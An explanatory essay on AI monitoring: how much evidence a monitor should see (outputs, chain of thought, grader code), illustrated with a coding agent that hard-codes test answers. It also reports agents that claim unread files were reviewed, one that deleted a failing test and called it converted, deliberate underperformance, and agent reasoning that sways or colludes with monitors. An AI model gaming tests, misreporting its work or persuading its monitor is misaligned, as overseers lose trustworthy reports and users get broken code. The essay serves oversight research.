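# How much an AI monitor should know about the system it checks

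## What a monitor is and what it could be shown

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads evidence about another AI system and flags misconduct. Researchers call that other system the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Today the policy is usually an agent, a language model that works through a long task by running commands and editing files, often with nobody watching. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing a system before release, monitoring it while it acts in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

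The monitor is often a language model too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models are commonly used to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and to block actions before they cause harm.

Developers have made different choices about how much to show a monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor in the company's coding product is not shown anything the agent writes about its own reasons. OpenAI does read its models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The two practices are compatible, and Anthropic calls them complementary, but the reasons for them conflict.

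### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that counts the working days between two dates. The agent can see two tests in the project. The correct answer is 5 in the first and 21 in the second. The agent fails to work out the calendar logic, so it adds two lines that return 5 for the dates in the first test and 21 for the dates in the second. Both tests pass, and the agent tells the user that it has fixed the function. A third test, which the agent never saw, uses different dates and fails.

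This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend. The reward signal is the score that training pushes a policy to increase, and for coding agents it often comes from a test suite. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) sets up almost exactly this situation. The agent sees two tests and is rewarded only for passing those, while the researchers hold back a third test to check whether the code is general. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, documents the same behaviour in larger projects, where agents memorise the visible tests in lookup tables instead of solving the task.

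A failed hidden test does not prove that an agent cheated, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. An agent that honestly rewrote the function but forgot about public holidays would also pass two tests and fail the third. In the invented example, the two added lines reveal the cheating, but real cases can be less clear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a date library, that added a condition because of how a visible test was configured. On its own, such a condition can look like ordinary program logic.

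Definitions of an offence also vary. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, whatever the result, but does not count only reading them. Its second detector examines only the submitted code, so the two detectors can give different verdicts on the same run.

### The evidence

Here is what a developer could hand to the monitor in the working-days case, running roughly from the least access to the most.

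| Evidence | In the example | Who produces it | Written by the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and tool calls | The edited function, the commands the agent ran, its closing message | The policy | Yes |
| The user's instructions | The request to repair the function | The user | No |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text before the edit | The policy | Yes |
| Reward signal and grader code | The score for passing two tests, and the code that computes it | The developer | No |
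| Facts about training and suspected goals | A note that earlier versions of the agent hard-coded answers | The developer or outside auditors | No |
| Activations | The numbers computed inside the model as it processes the text | The policy's internal computation | No, though they come from inside it |

A developer can choose which of these to give a monitor and doesn't have to add them in order. For example, it can supply activations but withhold the chain of thought, or disclose the grader code but nothing about suspected goals. An action-only monitor receives the task, the tool calls and the outputs, but not the chain of thought. Anthropic's receives even less, since it gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results.

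Two papers can both report on "chain-of-thought monitoring" but give their monitors different information. Anwar and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as one that reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the final output. Elsewhere, the same phrase refers to a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions.

Some useful facts fit none of the rows, such as whether a repository is public or private. Pushing code to a private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may be a leak, and the command may not show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving the monitor this kind of context about its surroundings after outside testers found attacks that the monitor had missed.

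The last column of the table matters because a policy's account of its conduct can be wrong. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared each final report with the log of the run. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. The policy also writes its tool calls, but these are actions as well as text. When the agent issues a delete command, the file is deleted, whereas its final report can describe work it never did.

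The policy's words can still be useful evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reproduces a session in which an agent deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert. The agent's summary for the user listed the tests as converted, but the agent had explicitly mentioned the removal in its reasoning a few lines earlier. A monitor shown only the summary would have been misled. One shown the reasoning would have seen the agent admit the deletion, and one shown the log of file edits could also have found it, with more effort.

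A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. Guan and colleagues give the example of an agent doing long multiplication that never writes down 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the working. They focus on monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of the policy's behavior from the evidence it has. On their account, monitorability depends on both the policy and the monitor, because the evidence has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it.

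Unlike a record of the run, the grader code and the facts about training show what behavior would be rewarded. A monitor told that the reward covers only two tests can work out how much reward a shortcut would get, whether or not the agent took it. A suspected goal is weaker evidence still, because it is only a hypothesis. No one can read raw activations directly, so developers train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to detect a property such as deception.

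### Measuring a monitor

In an invented example, an agent does 1,000 runs of tasks like the working-days repair and cheats in 20 of them. The monitor catches half of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

The monitor's true positive rate, the share of cheating runs that it flags, is 10 out of 20, or 0.5. Its false positive rate, the share of honest runs that it flags, is 0.02, or about 20 false alarms in 980 honest runs. A reviewer who opens all 30 or so flagged runs therefore finds cheating in about a third of them.

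Accuracy is a poor measure here because this monitor gives the right verdict on 97% of runs, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 98%.

One measure that avoids the trap is g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define as the true positive rate times the true negative rate (the share of honest runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone). The invented monitor scores 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing, and flagging at random can never average above 0.25. The measure also exposes gains that are not really gains. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), changing how a hint reached the policy raised the monitor's detection rate by 11 percentage points, yet g-mean² moved by only 0.01, because false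 alarms had risen too. (That paper uses a slightly more elaborate version, which combines the true negative rates from runs with and without the hint.)

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and flag the runs that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cheats but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC's weakness is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all honest work.

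None of these measures depends on how common cheating is, but the reviewer's workload does, and rates vary widely. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, which is close to the invented rate of 20 in 1,000. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the rate in tests by the safety firm Gray Swan ranged from 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the invented monitor checked an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time, only about one flag in six would be genuine, while at 62.8% nearly all of them would be.

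Anthropic's published figures show why a developer might not want to maximise g-mean². Its monitor has a fast first stage that blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines the actions the first stage flagged. Together, the two stages block only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. Multiplying the share of harmless actions allowed by the share of dangerous actions caught gives a g-mean² of roughly 0.85 for the first stage alone and 0.83 for both, so the second stage slightly lowers the score. But over 10,000 harmless actions it cuts the number of interruptions from 850 to 40, and people would probably turn off a coding tool that interrupted them 850 times. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

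All of this also assumes that somebody knows which runs really involved cheating. UK AISI checked its own monitor for cheating against examples people had identified by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

### Seeing, acting and teaching

Arguments about how much a monitor should know tend to merge three questions: what the monitor may see, what it may do, and what the policy or its training learns from it. Claude Code's monitor, for example, sees user messages and tool calls. It may block a command before the command runs, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in a human. The agent learns the reason for each block and receives an instruction to look for a safer path.

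Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. UK AISI used its cheating monitor to count attempts during evaluations, where a false alarm distorts the count but interrupts nobody. A monitor that can block actions needs a much lower false positive rate, or an easy way for the agent to recover, whatever evidence it reads.

People most often overlook the question of what information from the monitor goes into training. A developer can read the chain of thought and keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward signal, or reward the policy for reasoning that the monitor approves of, which puts pressure on the reasoning. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind. One can therefore consistently hold that monitors should read all of a policy's reasoning and that developers should use none of the findings in training.

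### Why more evidence might not help

For a perfect monitor, the amount of evidence would hardly be worth arguing about. Write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and Y for whether the run involved cheating. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading Z as well as X. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about cheating to someone who already knows the prompt. The left-hand side means that reading the reasoning never makes the ideal monitor less accurate. The right-hand side caps the benefit: reasoning that reveals nothing adds nothing.

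The first thing to weigh about any kind of evidence is its detection power, which bears on that upper limit. Detection power means whether the evidence lets the monitor catch cheating it would otherwise have missed. The chain of thought may add little if the two hard-coded lines are in plain view, but in a case like the Carbon patch it may supply most of what the monitor needs.

But the theorem concerns an ideal monitor. Real monitors misread reasoning and misjudge conduct, and the agent's own text can make these errors worse. For example, an agent might reason that the tests define the specification, so returning the expected values is correct. A monitor that reads this may come to agree. Anthropic says it removes the agent's prose because it could persuade the monitor.

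A monitor can approve faulty work without any persuasion from the policy if both models make the same mistake. If both treat public holidays as working days, for example, the monitor will approve the faulty function, a case of false agreement. This matters in practice because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. Extra evidence may not help much if both models misread it in the same way.

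Collusion is the remaining concern, and the most speculative. A colluding monitor recognises the cheating but lets it through because the two models are in effect working together. Information that they share might help them coordinate. Collusion and mistakes by the monitor both lower the true positive rate, so they look the same in the detection figures.

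## The case for showing the monitor everything

The main argument for giving a monitor full access is that it can then choose whether to use or disregard each piece of evidence.

The statistician David Blackwell turned this idea into a theorem. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" for any procedure that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, its user can achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other's user can. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the first user could simulate the second experiment using only their own observation and a source of random numbers.

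A monitor that has the working-days request, the agent's reasoning and the edited function can simulate having only the request and the function by ignoring the reasoning. The full file is therefore at least as informative as the partial one, however bad a missed cheat or a false alarm would be. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent cheated, two sources of information can be compared by their rates of false positives and missed cases. At any false positive rate that a developer will tolerate, an ideal monitor with the full file catches at least as many cheats as one with the partial file.

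The theorem assumes the monitor knows how probable each observation would be if the agent had cheated and if it had not. It also treats the evidence as fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that reasons differently because a monitor is reading. It ranks having both reasoning and code above having only one, but it gives no general ranking between the two, because a monitor usually can't simulate either from the other.

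### How much the reasoning can add

Anwar and colleagues proved their bound for a model with four parts. The prompt X leads to the chain of thought Z, X and Z together lead to the output O, and the property of interest Y depends only on X and O. In the working-days case, O is the edited function and Y is whether that function merely returns the expected numbers.

The gain δ lies between 0 and √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)). Both bounds come from comparing the probabilities an ideal monitor assigns to the two labels before and after it reads the reasoning. The monitor always picks the more likely label, so its chance of being right is the larger of the two probabilities. Its probabilities before reading are the averages of those it might assign afterwards, and the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima. Reading therefore can't lower the monitor's accuracy on average, so δ is at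 least 0.

For the upper limit, the larger probability can't rise by more than the total change in the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality caps that total change at the square root of twice the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over prompts and chains of thought, the KL divergence here equals I(Y; Z | X).

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 cheats, suppose that all the prompts are alike, and that in 12 of the cheating runs the agent writes in its reasoning that it will simply return the expected numbers, which it never writes in an honest run. An ideal monitor that sees only the prompt flags nothing and is right 98% of the time. One that also sees the reasoning flags those 12 runs and is right 99.2% of the time. So δ is only 1.2 percentage points, even though the share of cheats caught rises from zero to 60%.

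The bound is much looser than that. The reasoning in this example carries about 0.05 nats of information about cheating (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the bound allows a gain of up to 32 points. So when cheating is rare, the formula is little help in predicting how useful the reasoning will be.

Anwar and colleagues also work backward from a given accuracy to how much the reasoning must reveal for a monitor to reach it. If the prompt leaves a 50% chance of cheating, the monitor starts with one bit of uncertainty. To be right 70% of the time, it needs at least 0.119 bits from the reasoning, rising to 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 for 99%. A chain of thought that only hints at what the agent is doing might be enough for a useful warning, but not for a verdict that someone could rely on without checking.

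Reasoning can also be informative about the wrong thing. The authors split what it reveals about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left-hand side measures how well the reasoning predicts the output. The first term on the right is the part relevant to cheating, and the second is everything else. Suppose the agent's reasoning settles which date library to import and what to call its variables. Reading it makes the code easier to predict, but reveals nothing about cheating if honest and cheating runs make these choices in the same way. Informative reasoning is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a gain.

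### Why not just read the code?

If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal monitor that already has the output gains nothing from the reasoning. In the example, it would see the two hard-coded lines and catch all 20 cheats. This is one of the special cases in which Blackwell's theorem ranks the two kinds of monitor. The output contains everything the reasoning could reveal about Y, so an ideal monitor that reads the output never does worse than one that reads the reasoning.

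Anwar and colleagues bound the difference between these two readers by √(2 · I(Y; O | X, Z)), which depends on how much the output adds to what the reasoning already revealed about the property. The difference can be large only if the reasoning is compatible with many outputs and the property depends on which one the agent produces. In their example, a chain of thought correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but the code crashes because it passes a large matrix by value, a detail that isn't in the plan. A decision to hard-code the test answers, however, is part of the plan and may well appear in the reasoning.

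But a real monitor can struggle to interpret a program, even when the code settles whether the agent cheated. Suppose the agent had spread the expected answers across a configuration file and three helper functions. A monitor might need a long time to piece together the evidence from the code, whereas one sentence in the agent's reasoning could reveal the cheating.

Anwar and colleagues make this precise with usable information, a concept from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. For a given family of monitors, such as language models of a certain size, the usable information in a text is how much it reduces the best prediction error that any monitor in the family can achieve. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase when a computer processes data, because processing can make a buried fact easier to find. A monitor that reads the reasoning will do better in practice than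 one that reads only the output if the reasoning contains enough additional usable information to make up for both monitors' shortcomings.

A second answer is that Y doesn't have to be a property of the output. For many safety questions, I find this answer more important than the technical one.

  

A developer may want to know why the agent acted, or what it considered on the way. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' division between the outcome of a run, the process that led to it and the influences on it. To illustrate influences, the paper describes a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. Its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, and only the reason for them is alarming. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their causal model may not apply to questions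 like these. Even a monitor that interpreted outputs perfectly could need the reasoning to answer them.

### Two sources of error

A real monitor that reads the agent's reasoning must predict what the agent will produce and judge whether that output would count as cheating. Anwar and colleagues call the error in prediction the information gap, and measure it as the average KL divergence between the agent's actual outputs and the monitor's predictions. They call the error in judgement the elicitation error, which is the average KL divergence between correct judgements and the monitor's. If the two errors sum to ε, the monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε).

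Suppose the agent writes "handle the known cases directly". A monitor that takes this to mean proper calendar logic with a few shortcuts has an information gap. A monitor that correctly predicts the two hard-coded lines but judges them acceptable because the tests pass has made an elicitation error.

The distinction also supports full access. A monitor that can see the edited function doesn't have to predict it, so this kind of information gap disappears. (Using the policy as its own monitor also removes the gap, by construction.) But seeing the code doesn't teach the monitor to judge it, so full access doesn't fix elicitation error, which the authors expect to be the larger problem for current language models. Many known failures, such as monitors being distracted by misleading rationalisations, are of that type.

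Better instructions can reduce false alarms. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, monitored another model's solutions to maths problems and wrongly flagged 53.1% of the honest ones. The rate fell to 13.4% after researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the known flaw in the grading and to list ordinary mathematical techniques that were not cheating. They tuned the wording on a fixed set of 1,000 solutions, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. The monitor read the same kind of reasoning before and after the change, so most of its false alarms had come from how it judged that reasoning.

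### What monitors catch in practice

Much of the interest in reading a model's reasoning comes from work at OpenAI by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), who tested monitors on reward hacking in coding tasks. Bürger and colleagues summarise the result as highly reliable detection, and Anwar and colleagues cite it as a case where a monitor that read the reasoning outperformed one that read the output in practice. One reason is that the models often wrote openly about their misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples.

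Experiments by Anwar and colleagues show how much the value of the reasoning can vary between tasks. They trained small Qwen models, open models from Alibaba, on three tasks with flawed grading. The first was the Python task with two visible tests and one hidden test. The second was a set of hard maths problems, for which the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The third was translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the grader checked only that the result compiled. The monitor, another small Qwen model, saw the prompt and the reasoning but never the output.

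The table gives results at the end of training for policies rewarded only by the flawed graders, with no penalty on their reasoning. The last column is calculated from the other two, and it is a range because the published averages don't separate missed hacks from false alarms.

| Task | Outputs that were hacks | Monitor accuracy | Implied share of hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 95.7% | 92.5% | 92–97% |
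| Hard maths problems | 99.1% | 31.9% | 31–32% |
| Translation into Lean | 85.1% | 16.0% | 1–19% |

The monitor evidently got useful information from the reasoning. A monitor that flagged nearly everything could in principle have produced the Python figure, but this one was also right 92.1% of the time on a policy trained with all three tests, which hacked in only 7.0% of cases. Even if all its errors there were false alarms, it wrongly flagged less than 9% of the outputs without hacks.

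In the maths and Lean tasks, the reasoning often looked like a sincere attempt even though the output exploited the flaw. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss this, which is a reason to show the monitor everything. One of the Lean hacks was to submit a theorem stating only that "True" is true, which compiles but has nothing to do with the original statement. A monitor that compared the output with the request would have a good chance of noticing. The maths hack is harder to catch, because a monitor would have no reason to suspect a negative answer unless it could solve the problem or knew about the flaw.

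The models had 7 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the leading systems. The researchers had also encouraged two of the hacks, by training the Python policy on some examples of test-hacking beforehand and by hinting in the maths policy's instructions that negative answers would earn more reward. The results show that detection can differ greatly between tasks, but the percentages probably don't apply to current coding agents.

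### Does hard work have to show in the reasoning?

The case for reading a model's reasoning would be much stronger if the model could not do anything complicated without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues give an architectural reason to expect this. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last will eventually run out of layers, so the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. The chain of thought serves as the model's working memory, and people can understand it by default because models learn from so much human language.

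The paper distinguishes this need to think out loud from a tendency to do so. A model may explain a simple cheat in its reasoning even though it could have cheated without writing any reasoning out. A monitor can use that habit, but a developer shouldn't count on it lasting.

In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that a model's reasoning becomes monitorable when the task requires it. They used this idea to explain why earlier studies had found chains of thought so unreliable. In many of those studies, a model followed a hint about the answer to a question and didn't mention it. But the questions were easy enough to answer without reasoning, so the model could have settled on an answer first and written a justification afterwards.

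A follow-up paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), supports part of this claim. The study used correct answers by five models to difficult science, maths and puzzle questions. Another model graded each chain of thought on legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer). Average legibility ranged from 97% to nearly 100%, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. The scores fell, as they should, when the researchers scrambled the text or removed steps.

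High coverage means that the text contains one complete route to the answer. Even then, something else may also have affected the answer, and that influence may matter most when monitoring for misconduct. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of models' default behaviour, not as a substitute for tests with models that are trying to evade detection.

Bürger and colleagues looked for influences of this kind. In their clearest experiment, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records with 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory results. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they used only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one attribute at a time from the record and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought to see how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

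Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then knowing the patient's sex made a difference in at least a fifth of the correct answers it gave with that information, since (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2. If the reasoning is monitorable, it should use the patient's sex in at least a fifth of those correct answers.

In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never presented either as a factor. The researchers used another language model to read the chains of thought, but they checked a sample of its verdicts by hand for each failure and agreed with every one they checked.

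Attributes such as the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis mostly through the model's reasoning, probably by nudging many small steps, without ever appearing there as a reason. The researchers tested whether the model had instead used its reasoning for other parts of the diagnosis and considered the attribute separately at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without seeing the attribute and stopped it at the point where the answer had settled. They then added the attribute to the record and asked for a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the attribute's full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

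This refutes the simple claim that necessary reasoning is monitorable, but not the narrower claim, suggested by Bürger and colleagues, that reasoning will become monitorable when the suspicious part itself requires many consecutive steps of thought. They think the 2025 experiments by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues very likely tested that situation. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues used harmless medical and sports questions and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so how often real misconduct resembles the thyroid case remains open.

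The deciding factor, then, is how much thinking the misconduct takes, and the difficulty of the surrounding task is a poor guide to that. The results from Anwar and colleagues fit this reading. On the Python problems, reasoning hardly changed the model's success rate on the first attempt (69.4%, against 68.4% without reasoning), yet the monitor caught most of the hacks. On a sample of the maths problems, reasoning raised the share solved within four attempts from 16% to 34%, yet the monitor caught only about a third of the hacks. The maths hack involved putting a minus sign in front of a number, which took no thought.

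Hard-coding 5 and 21 in the working-days function takes hardly any thought either. The agent can copy the numbers from the tests without mentioning the plan, but a cheat this simple is easy to see in the code. An elaborate scheme might be harder to see there but would probably need more written reasoning. This is perhaps the best practical argument for giving a monitor both the code and the reasoning. A monitor with both could still miss misconduct that takes little thought and is hard to see, such as a slight bias in a long analysis. Korbak and colleagues warn that this gap could grow, because models that can do more in their activations will need to write less down.

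### From the ideal monitor to a real one

Blackwell's guarantee assumes that the monitor can ignore unhelpful evidence, and no one has shown that language models can do this. Anwar and colleagues note that a limited monitor can find a chain of thought harder to interpret even when it is strictly more informative. Such a monitor might miss the one sentence that matters in ten pages of honest reasoning, though an ideal monitor would find it.

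A developer can withhold some of the evidence that the monitor would otherwise have to ignore. To decide what to withhold, the developer tests the monitor with and without a given kind of evidence on runs where the truth is known, then keeps whichever version does better at a tolerable false positive rate. With enough labelled runs, having the option to show more evidence can't hurt performance on similar cases. But labelled examples of real misconduct are scarce, as Anthropic's 52 cases illustrate, and a comparison made on one policy may not hold for its successor.

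## The case for judging conduct without the agent's explanation

The agent under suspicion writes its own chain of thought, so it can use the text to sway the monitor's verdict as well as to inform it. Withholding the chain of thought from the monitor removes that risk.

An ideal monitor could safely read the agent's explanation, because it would have accurate figures for how often cheating and honest agents write each sentence. Suppose that in the 1,000 working-days runs, the agent writes "the tests define the specification" in 8 of the 20 cheating runs and in 10 of the 980 honest ones. That sentence would raise an ideal monitor's estimate of the chance of cheating from 2% to 44% (8 out of 18). A language model doesn't have these frequencies, so it may instead lower its estimate because the sentence seems reasonable.

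### The same monitor with and without the reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether a real monitor makes this mistake. They used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, habits that its later instructions would forbid. In one of five settings, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, the model advised people choosing between a safe and a risky option, or between a payoff now and a larger one later, and they always rewarded the same kind of advice.

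After each round of training, the model received about 60 new questions per setting, along with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. With more training, it broke these principles more often and engaged in more motivated reasoning, which works towards a conclusion already chosen and plays down reasons against it. In one case, the model was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It recommended the immediate payoff, on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

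The monitor was a copy of the same Llama model without the extra training. It judged each answer twice, once from the constitution and the final answer alone, and once with the reasoning added. Howe and Carroll counted the violations that the monitor caught without the reasoning but approved after reading it. That number rose during training in all five settings.

The comparison is good because the monitor and the answer stay the same and only the reasoning is added. The upward trend is harder to interpret because violations also became more common during training. The monitor may have approved more of them only because there were more, not because the justifications became more persuasive. Howe and Carroll also don't report how many violations the monitor missed without the reasoning but caught with it. Their result therefore shows that reasoning can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one,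 but not that this monitor did worse overall when it could read the reasoning.

The strongest evidence against the paper's warning comes from the paper itself. When Howe and Carroll used a more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent's reasoning misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, and the number didn't grow with training. A better monitor might therefore solve the problem without hiding the agent's reasoning.

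Howe and Carroll answer that developers usually rely on monitors much smaller than the models they check, because large ones are slow and expensive. Having a small monitor refer suspicious cases to a large one wouldn't help, because a justification that misleads the small monitor also keeps it from referring the case. They also doubt that a frontier model would do as well against a policy of its own size, because Gemini was considerably stronger than the policy it monitored.

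A monitor can also resist persuasion by flagging nearly everything. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same Gemini model to monitor six open models on multiple-choice questions, after planting misleading cues in the prompts. With Qwen3-14B as the policy, they estimate that the model switched to the planted answer without being caught in only 2.3% of all cases. But in 54.7% of all cases, the monitor raised an alarm even though the model had kept its original answer. Yang and colleagues think the monitor probably reacted to details of the reasoning, such as any mention of a cue. They didn't test a monitor that couldn't see the reasoning, so we don't know how many of the false alarms came from reading it. Howe and Carroll's figures for Gemini cover only missed violations, so we also don't know how many innocent answers it flagged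 in their study.

Howe and Carroll's study has other limits. They studied one small policy model and ran each experiment once. Training rewarded only behaviour that the constitution would later forbid, and they acknowledge that a leading developer would be unlikely to train a model that way. In the four advice settings, the prompt also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which invites it to justify that answer afterwards. When they instead told the model to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

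### Why candid reasoning can mislead

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Howe and Carroll point out that faithful reasoning can also be motivated, so it may still be unsafe to show a monitor.

Suppose the working-days agent, looking for a reason to stop, decides that the tests define the specification and writes that down. The explanation omits nothing about how the agent reached its decision, but a monitor that finds the argument convincing will still approve the cheat.

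Yang and colleagues report a case in which a model acknowledged relying on a misleading cue in the prompt's metadata, and the monitor excused this as reasonable use of the information provided. In the reverse case, a model concealed its reliance on a cue in its final response, but the monitor still flagged it. More candid models would make it easier to find out what happened, but the monitor would still have to recognise the misconduct. Failing to do so is the elicitation error that Anwar and colleagues describe, and it is harder to avoid here because the text under review can lead the monitor to the wrong judgement.

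### An average gain can hide losses

Whether a developer should show the reasoning seems at first to depend on which version of the monitor catches more cheats. The answer can hide a good deal. Suppose that, of the 20 cheating runs, the blind monitor flags 10. With the reasoning it flags 14, which looks like a clear improvement. Comparing the verdicts run by run gives a more mixed picture:

| | Flagged with the reasoning | Missed with the reasoning | Total |
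|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged blind** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Missed blind** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it caught seven cheats that it had missed without it, but it missed three that it had previously caught. The rise from 50% to 70% shows only the net effect, and Howe and Carroll report only the losses. Evaluations should publish both gains and losses, for cheats caught and for false alarms on honest runs.

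The paired counts also leave the gain uncertain. If the reasoning were equally likely to help or hurt, ten changed verdicts would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about a third of the time. The three losses could matter more than their number suggests if they are the runs in which the agent had most to justify.

### What happened to fingerprint examiners

Forensic scientists have argued about a similar problem for decades. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield. Several other experts confirmed the match, and Mayfield was arrested.

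Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this notorious mistake to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years of experience. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a definite match in a real investigation about five years earlier. The experts were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, a fourth said there wasn't enough information to decide, and only one stood by the original verdict.

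The study tested only five people, and the false story was an extremely strong suggestion. No comparison group re-examined old prints without the story, so some of the reversals could have been ordinary inconsistency. However, two other experts who knew nothing about the story judged all five pairs to be matches.

Larger studies suggest that context can influence experts without necessarily making them gullible. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave six comparisons to 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students. Some participants also received conclusions supposedly from another examiner, in some cases an internationally recognised one. This context made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match. The specialists who saw it made 4 errors, compared with 46 among twice as many students. Skill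 seems to have protected the specialists considerably, much as capability protected the monitors in Howe and Carroll's experiment.

The effect extends beyond fingerprints. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias. Researchers dispute how much this matters in ordinary casework. *Do observer effects matter* criticises a 2014 paper that had played down the problem, partly because that paper's scoring of cases appeared subjective.

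### Which information is relevant to the task

Examiners need some context, so someone has to decide what to withhold. *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (US National Commission on Forensic Science, 2015) proposed a test. When an examiner is analyzing a print, information is task-relevant if it can help the examiner estimate how probable the print's observed features would be if the suspect left it, or how probable they would be if someone else did.

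The fact that a print came from a curved surface passes the test, because curvature could explain a mismatch between two prints from the same finger. A confession fails because, although it makes the suspect's guilt more likely, it doesn't help the examiner judge how similar the prints should look if the suspect left them or if someone else did. The commission would leave the confession to police, prosecutors and jurors.

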